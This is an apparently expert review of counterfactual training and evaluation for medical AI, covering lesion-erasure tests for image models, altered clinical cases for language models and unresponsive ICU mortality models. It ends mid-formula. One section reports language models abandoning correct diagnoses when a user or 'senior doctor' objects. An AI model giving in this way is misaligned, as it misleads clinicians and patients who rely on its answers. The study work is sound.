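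The evidence against the twelve versions is less conclusive than the evidence about decision rules, because Gurram ran several versions only once and could have missed small improvements. A version trained by reinforcement learning raised the ESG on outside cases by 0.083, but it also called more healthy images diseased and missed a target set in advance.

### Other training methods

Other groups have also altered images or evidence during training, but mostly judged success by accuracy on standard questions.

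Zafar and colleagues trained a model named CORAL by reinforcement learning. Its reward for each question is

r = [1 if the answer is correct] + [0.5 if the answer changes when another image replaces the original]

The replacement is the most similar image with a different recorded answer. If that answer was recorded for another question, the correct answer to the original question may not have changed, in which case the reward encourages an error.

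CORAL answered 63.3% of the 400 questions correctly, up from 56.5% for its starting model. But accuracy rose more when the image was replaced with a blank grey one, from 43.5% to 51.0%, so the improvement doesn't show that CORAL uses the image more. It may partly come from familiarity with the questions, since the training and test material came from overlapping collections.

Zafar and colleagues also counted questions that a model got wrong with the real image but right with a scrambled one. The share fell from 14.0% to 6.0%, which they interpret as less hallucination. But a model that ignored the image completely would score 0%, because its answers would never change. They also report that CORAL kept the same answer for 70% of scrambled images, compared with 52% for the starting model, which suggests that it relies less on the image. They conclude that the method is useful but incomplete.

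Gurram added a similar reward to MedScope-4B's training, for answers that changed when the image was swapped, and found no clear gain. The model already distinguished the swapped images by a wide margin, so the reward rarely had any effect. Swapping a whole image changes so much that a model can respond to the swap without using the lesion.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *MMedPO*, made the change more local. Their method uses an automatic tool to find the likely lesion and covers it with noise. It then applies a form of DPO in which each pair of images contributes

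−s × log σ( α log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] − α log [π(y | x*) / π₀(y | x*)] )

- x is the original image, x* is the image with the noisy lesion, and y is the correct answer for the original.
- π is the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, and π₀ is the probability from the model before this training.
- σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, α sets the strength of the preference, and s gives more weight to pairs in which the tool was confident about the lesion.

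The loss falls when the answer becomes more likely with the lesion visible and less likely with it hidden. The full method, which also trains on invented wrong answers, raised accuracy on yes-or-no and other closed questions from 61.3% to 73.1% in one dataset and from 64.0% to 66.5% in another.

A control in the same study suggests that the position of the noise mattered little. Covering the whole image with noise, instead of just the lesion, lowered the average score from 59.88 to 58.88 in the first collection and from 46.98 to 46.91 in the second. Zhu and colleagues tested the model on ordinary images, so the results do not show whether it would output "absent" if a lesion were removed. Gurram adds that a model could learn to treat noise itself as the sign that a lesion is absent.

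In *When Models Learn to Ask Why*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model, MedCausalX, to correct its own reasoning. They altered the location or type of a disease, sometimes in the image and sometimes only in the labels or the written reasoning. Each training example contains a flawed chain of reasoning, a marker that prompts the model to check it, and then the correct chain. They trained the model further with DPO and reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers, the right format and agreement between successive steps.

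Lin and colleagues report that diagnostic consistency rose by 5.4 points and hallucination fell by more than 10 points. None of the three rewards directly tests whether the answer changes when the finding disappears, and reasoning can be consistent even when its first step is wrong. Lin and colleagues describe their alterations as approximations to real interventions on the anatomy or disease.

Two other methods aim to reduce the question's influence on the answer. *Eliminating Language Bias for Medical Visual Question Answering with Counterfactual Contrastive Training* (Wan, Teng and colleagues, 2025) combines such training with a component that picks out key regions of the image, and introduces a test set sensitive to language bias. According to Gurram, Med-CAP, a 2026 method by Huang and colleagues, alters a model's internal image features instead of the image. It also estimates what the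 model would answer from the question alone and subtracts that estimate from the model's score.

Gurram tried the subtraction on MedScope-4B's first stage, using a grey image to estimate the influence of the question:

adjusted score = score(image, question) − w × score(grey image, question)

With a fixed weight w, the amount subtracted is the same for every version of a case. Subtracting it therefore cannot change whether the erased or the intact version scores higher, although it can make scores from different questions more comparable. In the test, it hardly changed the AUROC. The share of intact lesions the model found rose from 50.6% to 67.5%, but its ESG with TELEA fell from 0.398 to 0.325, so the model had mostly become more likely to answer "present".

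### The missed pneumothoraxes

MedScope-4B failed most seriously when Gurram tested it on 316 new cases from outside sources. It answered "no" for all 48 X-rays with a pneumothorax, with a stated probability close to 100%. Across all 316 cases, it answered correctly for 47.6% of intact lesions, compared with 74.1% for Gemini 4 Argon, but it reported fewer erased lesions as present (8.3% against 31.5%).

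Low image quality was not the main cause. Gurram recovered 42 of the films at full resolution, but the final model still found none, while Gemini found 69%. MedScope-4B had found 40% after the first and second training stages, but the third stage, which mixed in ordinary medical questions, removed that ability.

The training data help explain this. Only 54 of about 7,000 chest X-ray views in the first stage came with a question about pneumothorax, and the correct answer to 80% of those questions was "no". The validation set Gurram used to choose between the stages contained no pneumothorax, so the selection rule did not penalize the third stage for losing that diagnosis. The third stage passed with a lower rate of false reports on healthy images.

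The models reported findings less readily, which is part of the problem, but lowering the threshold would not have solved it. One of the twelve model versions, which had more trainable parameters, reported a pneumothorax in 25 of the 48 films that showed one. It also reported one in 21 of the 48 copies with the pneumothorax erased and in 12 of 48 healthy films, so it had hardly learned to recognise the condition.

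Adding patients worked better than changing the method. Gurram added 150 people with a pneumothorax and 150 without to the third training stage, and the model found 27 of 100 pneumothoraxes in new patients. With the same patients in all three stages, it found 53 of 100 and gave a false alarm on 5 of 100 healthy films. The fully retrained model's ESG on another group of outside cases also rose, from 0.597 to 0.739. None of the twelve method changes had produced that large a gain over its comparison model.

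Even so, the retrained model missed 47 of the 100 pneumothoraxes. It also became worse at brain tumours from one outside source, where its ESG fell from 0.41 to 0.31. Gurram created the retrained model after discovering the failure and trained it only once, so the original MedScope-4B remains the study's main result.

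## Does counterfactual training make clinical language models more reliable?

Counterfactual training has raised the accuracy of some clinical language models. But the tests either came from the same generator as the training data or contained no altered cases. They therefore do not show whether a trained model would change its diagnosis when one decisive detail in a new patient's history changes.

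### One changed detail

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, measured how often language models miss such a detail. They built 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. In the second version of each case, the decisive evidence points to another disease, while the rest of the story stays the same. This is a simplified pair from their collection:

| | Original case | Altered case |
|---|---|---|
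| Patient | Man of 22, smoker | Same |
| Symptoms | Sudden stabbing chest pain, shortness of breath, fast pulse, low oxygen | Same |
| Family history | Pneumothorax | Same |
| Own history | Pneumothorax | Deep vein thrombosis (a clot, usually in the leg) |
| Correct diagnosis | Pneumothorax | Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs) |

An embolism and a pneumothorax can both kill, but doctors treat an embolism with anti-clotting drugs and a large pneumothorax by draining the air. The ordinary language model in this example diagnosed a pneumothorax both times.

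To make the pairs, Chen and colleagues started with simulated patients for whom two diseases were almost equally likely. A language model then replaced the details that favoured one disease with details that favoured the other. At least two of three judge models had to accept the new diagnosis. Four physicians checked 1,500 pairs and accepted 96.1% of them.

GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the original cases correctly. Of every 100 pairs, it solved both versions in about 16. In another 38 it solved only the original, repeating that diagnosis for the altered case in 28 and giving a third diagnosis in 10. The study's main measure, the bias trap rate, is the share of solved originals for which the model repeats the same diagnosis for the altered case. It was 51.9% for GPT-5 and ranged from 36.7% to 66.1% across 15 models. The model with the lowest rate solved both versions in only 3.2% of pairs, so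 a low bias trap rate alone does not show that a model is reliable.

The researchers chose borderline patients, so these figures do not measure how often models err in ordinary practice. The scoring is also limited, because a model that listed both conditions but put pneumothorax first would fail, even though a doctor would order a scan for this man rather than decide from his history.

Chen and colleagues' remedy is a system that looks up medical evidence and earlier solved cases, without retraining the model. It raised the share of pairs solved in both versions from 11.9% to 24.2%. Most of that gain came from solving more of the originals. Among solved originals, the share whose altered version was also solved rose only from 29% to 35%.

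### Can models write their own counterfactuals?

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) asked six models to alter 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, the model had to find the smallest realistic change that would make a different, specified answer correct, and then answer the new version. Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid.

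One success involved the first dose of heparin, an anti-clotting drug. The question gives the dose as 60 mL per kilogram of body weight times 0.5 units per mL, so changing the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg raises the correct answer from 1,500 to 3,000 units.

In 385 of the 672 failures, the model changed a detail that did not affect the answer. One model, for example, changed only the sex of a man with inflamed bowels. Another 175 attempts changed too much of the case, and 104 restated the desired answer without changing the clinical facts. Models that answered the original questions well did not always write valid counterfactuals. A version of DeepSeek R1 answered 81.6% of the questions correctly but wrote valid counterfactuals for 10.0%, while the medical model MedGemma 27B answered 87.1% correctly and wrote valid counterfactuals for 63.3%.

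The 25.3% is rough. The target was the first other option on the list, and some options may be impossible to reach with one small change. In the heparin question, the option "30 units" would require a patient who weighs 1 kg. GPT-4o mini, one of the six models under test, also judged whether most of the attempts were plausible, and no clinician checked them. Still, a team that lets a language model write its training pairs should expect to discard many of them.

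### Four training methods

Four recent projects tried to make clinical language models more reliable through training, and two of them used counterfactual examples. *MediEval* (Qu and Färber, 2025) introduced CoRFu, which trains a model to prefer statements that fit a patient's record. *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turned clinical guidelines into questions about real and altered patient facts. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to keep a correct answer when a user objects. *MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues, 2026) trained a model for maternal and child health and tested it on paired cases.

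| Method | Counterfactuals in training? | What the test altered | Training and test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoRFu | Yes | Statements about a patient | Same generator, different patients |
| MedGuideX | Yes | Nothing | Different sources |
| Resilience-oriented fine-tuning | No | The user's behaviour | Same pool, different questions |
| MamaReason | No | Clinical findings | Different sources |

CoRFu and MedGuideX both prepare their edits in advance, unlike Luu and Inoue's method, which derives them from the model's own predictions.

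### CoRFu: a heavier penalty for confident mistakes

Qu and Färber wanted models to check whether a medical statement is true in general and whether it fits the patient's record. They took records from 2,015 hospital admissions and used medical databases to generate four kinds of statement. Here are simplified examples for a patient who takes omeprazole for acid reflux and atenolol for high blood pressure:

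| Statement | True in general? | Fits the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Omeprazole treats reflux | Yes | Yes |
| Aluminium hydroxide treats reflux | Yes | No, the patient does not take it |
| Atenolol treats reflux | No | Seemingly, since both terms appear |
| Insulin treats reflux | No | No |

The model must sort statements into these four kinds. Qu and Färber single out two errors as dangerous. "Hallucinated support" means mistaking the second kind for the first, and "truth inversion" means mistaking the third kind for the first.

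CoRFu extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Zhu and colleagues used with medical images. Each training example contains a record c, a true and supported statement y₊, and an altered statement y₋. The training computes a margin S and then a loss:

S = β log [π(y₊ | c) / π₀(y₊ | c)] − β log [π(y₋ | c) / π₀(y₋ | c)]

loss = −log σ(S) + λ × S² (the last term applies only if S is negative)

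π, π₀ and σ have the same meanings as in the formula for images, with π₀ coming from a fixed reference model. β sets the scale of the margin and λ the weight of the penalty. S is negative when the model, relative to the reference, has moved towards the altered statement.

With λ at 0.5, the value Qu and Färber used, a slight mistake of S = −0.2 has a loss of 0.80 plus a penalty of 0.02. A confident mistake of S = −2 has a loss of 2.13 plus a penalty of 2.00, which almost doubles the total. The formula penalizes confidence regardless of the medical consequences, so only the choice of training pairs can focus it on preventing dangerous errors.

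The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The F1 score for a category combines the share of the model's assignments to that category that are correct with the share of the category's statements that the model finds. Macro-F1 is the average F1 score over the four kinds of statement.

| Training | Macro-F1 | F1, true and supported | Hallucinated support | Truth inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
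| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.5 | 83.6 | 28.2% | 21.1% |
| DPO | 59.5 | 53.5 | 32.7% | 27.9% |
| CoRFu | 77.9 | 73.2 | 18.2% | 0.0% |

Qu and Färber (2026) highlight this gain of 16.4 points in the conference version of *MediEval*. The baseline is fair because it was also trained on these four kinds of statement. The gain may be slightly smaller than stated, since CoRFu's four category scores average 77.2, not 77.9.

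The disappearance of truth inversion is harder to interpret. The winning version trained only on pairs of the first and second kinds, so its preference training included no false statements. A version that trained on the third kind still made the error 11.5% of the time. The winning model may have become less likely to label any statement true and supported. Its F1 score for such statements fell by 10 points, probably because it rejected more genuine ones. But this can't explain the whole gain, since the model also became much better at identifying each of the other three kinds. Qu and Färber warn against reading too much into a zero. GPT-5 and GPT-4o also had no truth inversions, but neither ever used the label for the third kind.

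The result also depends on which pairs are used. With another model, Qwen3-8B, the same pairing raised macro-F1 from 59.9 to 71.0. The four other pairings Qu and Färber tried did worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

The test patients were new, but the same program generated the training and test statements, so a model can score higher by learning how the program swaps terms. The two critical error rates also give harmless and dangerous mistakes equal weight. Wrongly believing that a patient takes a particular antacid rarely matters, but the same mistake about a blood thinner could be fatal. The task is to choose one of four labels, so it doesn't test how the model would write advice or whether it would refuse a dangerous request.

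### MedGuideX: guidelines as computer programs

Deciding the correct answer for an altered patient is a recurring difficulty in counterfactual training. Shen and colleagues let a program decide:

1. They selected 841 US guideline documents, and a language model extracted the recommendations.
2. They converted each recommendation into a decision tree and then into a short program. After automatic checks, 2,793 programs remained.
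3. They ran each program on a set of patient facts. The facts and the output form a factual question and its answer.
4. They changed one fact and ran the program again to get the answer to a counterfactual question. The model sees the first answer, but some of the facts stay hidden, so it has to infer them.
5. They fine-tuned a model on about 5,000 questions of each type, then applied reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, on the factual questions only.

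Suppose a guideline lowers a drug's dose if kidney function is below 30 or if the patient takes a certain second drug. A patient has a kidney function of 45 and gets the standard dose, but the question omits whether she takes the second drug. The model should infer that she does not, because otherwise her dose would already be lower. If her kidney function then drops to 25, the correct answer becomes the lower dose.

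The accuracy of the answers depends on how well language models translated each guideline into a program and checked the result. But a correct program can consistently label any number of altered patient cases.

Shen and colleagues tested the result on ordinary medical benchmarks, which came from other sources:

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-9B, the starting model | MedGuideX-9B | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
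| Published case reports | 32.7% | 41.4% | 8.7 |
| Licensing exam questions | 73.2% | 80.1% | 6.9 |
| Acute abdominal disease | 81.6% | 85.2% | 3.6 |
| Emergency department diagnoses | 25.7% | 28.7% | 3.0 |

This is good evidence that the training improved ordinary accuracy, with two caveats. Shen and colleagues chose the final version of the model by its validation performance on the first two benchmarks, which also show the largest gains. An average gain can also hide new errors. On the published case reports, the model corrected 133 of the starting model's wrong answers but got 55 others wrong that the starting model had right, and how much those errors matter for patient safety depends partly on what conditions the 55 patients had.

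It is less clear how much the counterfactual questions contributed. In fine-tuning, a mixture of factual and counterfactual questions worked better than either type alone, but in reinforcement learning, factual questions worked best. Training on the plain text of the guidelines lowered average accuracy from 53.3% to 48.5%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from turning guidelines into questions with checkable answers.

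The training data also lacked an important control. Shen and colleagues generated 7,993 altered cases and discarded the 788 in which the recommendation stayed the same, so the change alters the recommendation in every counterfactual question they kept. A model can therefore learn to give a different answer whenever a question mentions a change. The discarded cases could have guarded against this shortcut, as Gurram's control edits did against a similar one in images. The benchmarks cannot detect the shortcut because their questions don't come in pairs.

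### Holding a diagnosis under pressure

Xiao and colleagues used MED-STRESS, a set of 800 medical questions, to test whether models keep a correct answer when the user pushes for another but the patient's facts stay the same. The model first answers without pressure. If it is right, the user challenges it over three more turns with repeated doubt, a senior doctor's disagreement, a plausible but wrong argument, or a warning that another answer is safer.

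GPT-4o answered 97.9% of the questions correctly at first, but kept 41.5% of its correct answers to the end. It abandoned 96.2% of its correct answers when a senior doctor disagreed, compared with 16.2% when they were simply doubted repeatedly. Llama-3.1-8B kept 1.6% of its correct answers across all four kinds of pressure, while Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 92.2%.

Xiao and colleagues used resilience-oriented fine-tuning to train Llama on correct step-by-step answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that had kept 86.2% of its correct answers. They report that the training nearly eliminates answer changes. It teaches the model to keep its answer when nothing relevant has changed, so its purpose is closer to that of adversarial training than counterfactual training.

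The training and test questions do not overlap, but both come from a pool that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had all answered correctly. A model that answers wrongly under pressure has therefore probably given in to the pressure rather than lacked the knowledge. However, this selection also leaves out the difficult cases in which a model most needs correction.

A more basic weakness is that the stability scores count only cases where the first answer is correct and the objection is wrong, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. Before any training for resilience, Llama's first answer was wrong in nearly a third of cases. If training makes a model equally resistant to changing wrong answers, a doctor who notices a missed embolism will no longer be able to correct the model. A fair test would also challenge wrong answers with sound evidence and count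 how many the model corrects.

### MamaReason: paired tests and unfinished answers

Adewuyi and colleagues built MamaReason by fine-tuning Gemma 4 31B, an openly available model, on 10,122 examples of clinical reasoning. They then applied reinforcement learning on 1,000 short case descriptions, with rewards for the diagnosis, the findings, the urgency and the treatment. Only the test, MamaBench, is counterfactual. It has 217 pairs of related cases with different diagnoses, and a pair counts as solved only if the model gets both cases right. The two cases can differ in several findings, so the test is less precise than one that changes a single fact.

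The share of pairs solved depended heavily on how the researchers collected the answer:

| How the model answers | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, without written reasoning | 52.1% | 53.5% |
| After reasoning of limited length | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| The same, with a request to finish if no answer appears | 60.8% | 63.6% |

Asking the model to finish added 17 to 18 points, while reinforcement learning added at most 3. In more than a fifth of the individual cases, the model reached the limit or otherwise failed to give a usable answer. After reinforcement learning, this happened in 94 cases, and in at least 67 of them the unfinished reasoning already contained the diagnosis the model gave when asked to finish.

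A model can score low on paired cases even if it noticed the changed facts and reached the right diagnosis, because it may fail to give that diagnosis in its answer. This failure also matters in an emergency, but the remedy is a better answering procedure rather than more counterfactual training. Studies that compare models on paired cases therefore need to use the same answering procedure for every model.

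### When the altered evidence is false

Models score well on paired tests by following altered facts, but sometimes they should question what they read. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) built MedCounterFact to study this conflict. They took 203 questions about a treatment's results in clinical trials and supplied the trial reports. Then they replaced the treatment throughout with an invented word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic or illegal substance such as mustard gas or heroin.

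Without the trial reports, the nine models often answered "uncertain" to the altered questions. With the reports, they mostly reached the same conclusions as for the real treatment, and no model refused to answer on safety grounds. Telling the models to be sceptical helped little, raising each model's average rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points compared with the original questions. In their written reasoning, some models noted a problem, while others explained it away. One suggested that "SIM card" might mean a flat, absorbable material.

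The models' behaviour can be defended, because they are asked what the given studies show, and "a benefit" is an accurate summary of a report in which heroin has one. Mo and colleagues accept that models should usually stick to the evidence they receive, and they don't prescribe one right response to every altered report. But a doctor would object to such a report, and a confident summary without a warning could mislead a patient.

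Counterfactual training could make this worse. MedGuideX's questions require the model to accept each altered fact and work out the consequences, and the pairs in *MedEinst* reward the same habit. CoRFu teaches a model to reject false statements, but the model always checks them against a genuine record, so it gets no practice in doubting the record itself.

### What the training data would need

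To teach a model both to follow evidence and to question it, a training set needs cases that look alike but call for different responses. For example:

| Training case | Desired response |
|---|---|
| The patient's history changes from pneumothorax to deep vein thrombosis | Change the diagnosis |
| A detail with no bearing on the diagnosis changes | Keep the diagnosis |
| A senior doctor disagrees without giving a reason | Keep the diagnosis and explain it |
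| A senior doctor points to a new test result | Reconsider the diagnosis |
| A trial report credits heroin with lowering blood pressure | Summarise the claim, warn that it is implausible, and do not recommend the drug |
| A trial report finds that arsenic trioxide works against one type of leukaemia | Accept the finding, since this is an established treatment |

The heroin and arsenic cases belong together because a model trained only on the first could learn to reject any report that mentions a poison, and would then reject the life-saving treatment in the arsenic case. The two cases with a senior doctor also belong together, because a model that always defers to the doctor, or never does, would get at least one of them wrong.

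Edits meant to be irrelevant need just as much care. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues added a patient's race and sex to their exam questions, and the answer changed in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons. Some of these changes were probably random, because the medical models' settings allowed different answers to the same question. Others may have come from faulty edits. In one case, the program put "A 45-year-old white male presents with" in front of a description of a 25-year-old woman. Training a model to ignore edits like that would teach it to overlook contradictions in a record.

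A model can also raise too many false warnings when dangerous claims are rare. If one report in 1,000 contains a dangerous false claim, a model that flags all of these and 2% of the sound reports would raise about 20 false warnings for every correct one, and staff would soon stop reading them. Researchers therefore need to measure how often a trained model refuses or warns on ordinary questions, and how often it rejects evidence that is surprising but true. They also need test cases labelled by clinicians and generated by a different program from the one used for training, to find out whether the model has learned to judge evidence or only to recognise how one program alters a case.

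## Do risk models recognise critically ill patients, and can training fix it?

Many intensive-care risk models don't raise an alarm when a patient's vital signs become dangerous. Training can make them respond, but the methods tried so far also caused many more false alarms. The main evidence comes from *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (Pias, Afrose and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took the records of stable patients and altered them to describe critically ill ones. Pias then tried to repair the models in a doctoral dissertation, *Methodologies for Systematic Evaluation and Targeted Mitigation of Deficiencies* (2025).

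The models use measurements from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to estimate the probability of death in hospital. The main models raise an alarm when this probability is above 0.22. If someone edits a stable patient's record so that breathing slows to five breaths a minute, the estimated risk should rise. A model that keeps its original answer when the correct answer has changed is making an error called excessive invariance.

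### Why an ordinary test hides the problem

Pias and colleagues trained models on two American collections of intensive-care records, MIMIC-III and eICU. Death was the outcome in 13.2% of the 21,139 MIMIC-III samples and 11.5% of the 30,681 eICU samples. A model that predicted survival for everyone in MIMIC-III would be right 86.8% of the time.

Measuring sensitivity to deaths identifies that model, but not one that misses only a rare kind of death. The MIMIC-III test set holds 15% of the samples, or about 3,170 patients and 420 deaths. When Pias later sorted these patients by vital sign, only 29 had a critically low breathing rate and only two had critically low blood glucose. The published rates are consistent with three deaths among the 29. A model that missed all three would lose less than one percentage point of sensitivity.

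The training data have the same gap. Averages don't help much either, because very low and very high values are both dangerous but can cancel out. For example, systolic pressures (the higher number in a blood pressure reading) of 60 and 180 average to a healthy 120. In MIMIC-III, the average systolic pressure was 121 among survivors and 117 among those who died, and average body temperature differed by less than 0.1 °C.

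### Making a critically ill test patient

Most of the altered records came from a simple procedure:

1. Choose a real patient who survived with stable, roughly normal vital signs.
2. Choose a vital sign and a value within the range seen in the data, such as 40 breaths a minute.
3. Replace all 48 hourly readings with random values close to that number, and leave the other vital signs alone.
4. Label the record "death" if the value is in a range that the medical literature treats as critical.
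5. Repeat for every other value in the range.

The researchers used data from five survivors to make 7,075 records with one vital sign changed, 42,500 with two and 126,950 with six. They varied the Glasgow Coma Scale score in another 970 records. The scale rates consciousness from 3 to 15 by adding up scores for eye, speech and movement responses.

The researchers made 12 more records by gradient ascent, starting from the records of three other survivors and changing them to raise the model's loss for the label "survives". Adversarial examples are made with the same search, but their changes are kept small. Here the changes had no such limit, and the correct answer changed along the way, so the results are counterfactual examples.

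Gradient ascent can miss a model's blind spots because it changes the inputs the model already responds to. Where the model ignores a vital sign, the gradient is close to zero and gives the search little direction. In the dissertation's runs on oxygen saturation, the search reached 0%, and the three trained copies of the main network still gave a risk of at most 0.15. The 12 records used for testing did not include these runs.

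### What the models missed

The table shows accuracy for three models trained on MIMIC-III. The LSTM is a neural network that reads the measurements hour by hour, and the channel-wise LSTM first processes each vital sign separately. Logistic regression adds up weighted summaries, such as the average and maximum of each vital sign. The tests covered each vital sign's whole range, including normal values, so even a model that never raised an alarm would get some records right. The third column estimates that model's score from the ranges.

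| Vital sign | Critical values | Never raising an alarm | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | Up to 10, or 24 and above | 13% | 65% | 13% | 59% |
| Temperature (°C) | Up to 35, or 39 and above | 23% | 59% | 23% | 46% |
| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | Up to 90, or 180 and above | 25% | 35% | 30% | 25% |
| Diastolic pressure (mmHg) | Up to 60, or 120 and above | 24% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
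| Oxygen saturation | Below 90% | 11% | 11% | 11% | 39% |
| Glucose (mg/dL) | Up to 54, or 250 and above | 33–34% | 34% | 34% | 34% |

In 11 of the 18 combinations, the model scored no better than one that never raised an alarm. None of the three recognised dangerous glucose levels.

When six vital signs were dangerously low, the channel-wise LSTM recognised 98.4% of the records, the LSTM 68.8% and logistic regression 12.3%. All three did worse when six vital signs were dangerously high, recognising 40.1%, 22.5% and 0.15% respectively. Logistic regression also gave every record with six dangerously high values a lower risk than the healthy patient it came from. Its predicted risk can only move in one direction as a vital sign rises, so if it treats a low temperature as dangerous, a fever lowers the predicted risk.

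The study's best-known result is that mortality models failed to recognise 66% of injuries. Pias and colleagues do not explain the calculation, but the closest match is the coma-scale test, where each of the two LSTMs was right in 33.3% of cases and logistic regression was right in all of them. The 66% therefore probably describes only two of the three models. Virginia Tech's press release *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* applies the figure to hospitals, claiming that such models would miss 66% of critical injuries there. The test can't support that claim, because its records don't represent the mix of patients a hospital receives.

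The errors on the coma scale are still striking. The channel-wise LSTM predicted a risk of 0.01 for a patient who opened their eyes and spoke normally but made no movement. The predicted risk rose to 0.58 when the movement score improved from 1 to 3.

Other kinds of model had different weaknesses. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, responded to both high and low systolic blood pressure but missed very slow breathing and high fever. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, responded well to most vital signs but not to very fast breathing. Two other tree-based methods, XGBoost and AdaBoost, hardly responded to any changes.

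On the 12 records made by gradient ascent, the LSTM raised an alarm for eight, and the other two models for four each. The LSTM's count could easily have been different, because for each of the nine records with one worsening vital sign, one of its three trained copies gave a risk of 0.22 or 0.23, right at the threshold, and the other two gave lower risks. The search had probably stopped as soon as the copy it was using reached the threshold. So a deterioration that brought one copy to the threshold often left another copy, trained on the same patients, below it.

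### Could these patients exist?

Some of the test records describe patients who could not exist. The five starting patients had average systolic pressures of 106 to 122. When the researchers raised only the diastolic pressure, the lower number in a reading, to between 120 and 250, it equalled or exceeded the systolic pressure in almost every record, which is physically impossible. One coma-scale record describes a patient who converses normally but neither opens their eyes nor moves in response to anything. Three of the five starting patients were also not healthy by the test's own standard, since their average diastolic pressures were below 60, which counts as critical.

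Doctors' ratings partly address this objection. Two doctors estimated the risk of death for 18 altered records, and every estimate was between 0.30 and 0.95, above the alarm threshold. One record had a blood pressure of 52/48, a heart rate of 21, an oxygen saturation of 34% and a glucose level of 22. The doctors put the risk at 0.75 and 0.95, while the LSTM predicted 0.08. Doctors can therefore agree that a record describes an emergency even when it is strange. They agreed less on severity, and for one patient with a falling temperature their estimates were 0.90 and 0.40.

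But the doctors rated only 18 of 177,507 records, and the article's list of contributions suggests that both were co-authors. They rated none of the records in which a single vital sign was held at a steady abnormal value, so the labels used for the table come entirely from published ranges. Also, when a reading is impossible, the best response may be to check the sensor rather than predict death.

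A more serious problem is that many real patients with critical values survive. The published rates are consistent with 15 deaths and 50 survivors among the 65 patients in the MIMIC-III test set with critically high glucose. Labelling every such patient "death" correctly teaches a model that critical values raise the risk of death, but it exaggerates that risk.

The cancer tests show this even more clearly. Pias and colleagues trained a small neural network on 248,751 breast cancer records to predict five-year survival, and labelled altered patients with tumours of grade 2 or above as unlikely to survive. When they changed survivors' records to grade 3, the network raised an alarm for only 7.4%, which counts as a failure. But 81% of patients with grade 3 tumours in the original data survived (66,121 of 81,749), so it was often reasonable to keep predicting survival.

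The network also raised no alarm for any tumour size when that was the only change, but it recognised at least 90% of cases that combined the most advanced tumour size, lymph node stage and grade. A similar network for lung cancer responded better to single changes, raising an alarm for 80.1% of records with altered tumour sizes and 92.9% of those with more cancerous lymph nodes.

A fairer test requires only that the predicted risk rise, by any amount, when a patient gets worse. The models failed this test too. When six vital signs were dangerously high, the LSTM's predicted risk rose in only about two thirds of the records, and logistic regression's never rose. This is stronger evidence of a fault than the accuracy figures, because the test doesn't require the models to predict death for patients who might live.

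### Why oversampling did not help

The usual remedy for rare outcomes is to give them more influence during training. Pias and colleagues tried three ways of doing this with the LSTM. SMOTE creates artificial deaths by blending the records of patients who died. AdaSyn does the same but concentrates on cases that are hard to classify. Reweighting leaves the data unchanged and makes each death count more in the loss. In MIMIC-III, a death counted about six times as much as a survival.

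None of them solved the problem. With SMOTE, the LSTM still predicted low risk for very fast breathing, high fever and high systolic pressure. AdaSyn improved the response to high systolic pressure but did poorly on the other tests. Reweighting mostly made no difference, though it slightly improved the response to low systolic pressure in the model trained on eICU and worsened it in the one trained on MIMIC-III.

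If SMOTE blends the records of two patients who died while breathing 18 and 26 times a minute, the new record will have a rate between 18 and 26. Blending these records can't produce an example of a patient breathing 50 times a minute. Reweighting adds no new values. Both methods correct the proportion of deaths in the data, but the models still lack examples of particular ways of being critically ill.

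Copying rare cases can work when there are enough of them to learn from. In another part of the dissertation, Pias predicted type 2 diabetes from health surveys. Among people aged 30 to 34, a standard model recognised only 30% of those with diabetes, despite an AUROC of 0.84. This age group included 324 people with diabetes and 10,864 without. Copying the diabetes cases up to 34 times and selecting a separate model for each age group raised sensitivity among people aged 30 to 44 by 26% to 40%. Those few hundred cases probably contained enough information, and the standard model had given them too little weight. Three deaths among patients with very slow breathing give a model much less to learn from.

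### Could adversarial training make the problem worse?

Pias and colleagues argue that making a risk model more robust could make it even less responsive. Their concern is with a common measure of robustness, the Lipschitz constant K, which limits how quickly the output can change:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K × ‖x − x′‖

Suppose a stable patient has a predicted risk of 0.05 and a systolic pressure of 120, and one standard deviation is 20. A fall to 70 is a change of 2.5 standard deviations. If K is 0.05 per standard deviation, the predicted risk can rise by at most 0.125, to 0.175. This is below the alarm threshold of 0.22, so the model cannot trigger an alarm even though the patient is in danger. If K is 0.1, the predicted risk can reach 0.30, and an alarm is possible.

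Adversarial training does not set K directly, but it has a similar effect. Han and colleagues showed that, in image classifiers, it acts roughly like a penalty on steep gradients. It could therefore make a risk model that already reacts too little to glucose react even less.

As with images, the harm depends on the perturbation budget. If the budget allows systolic pressure to change by only 2 mmHg, a model can still predict steadily higher risk as the pressure falls from 120 to 70 mmHg, provided it was trained on enough patients with low pressure to learn that low pressure matters.

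All of this is inference, because Pias and colleagues did not train a model adversarially. A direct test would be to train the same LSTM with and without adversarial examples and compare the two versions on the altered patients.

### Building medical rules into the loss

Pias's main remedy in the dissertation adds a penalty when the predicted risk disagrees with a medical rule:

loss = L(ŷ, y) + λ × Σᵢ wᵢ (ŷ − uᵢ)², where uᵢ = aᵢzᵢ² + bᵢ

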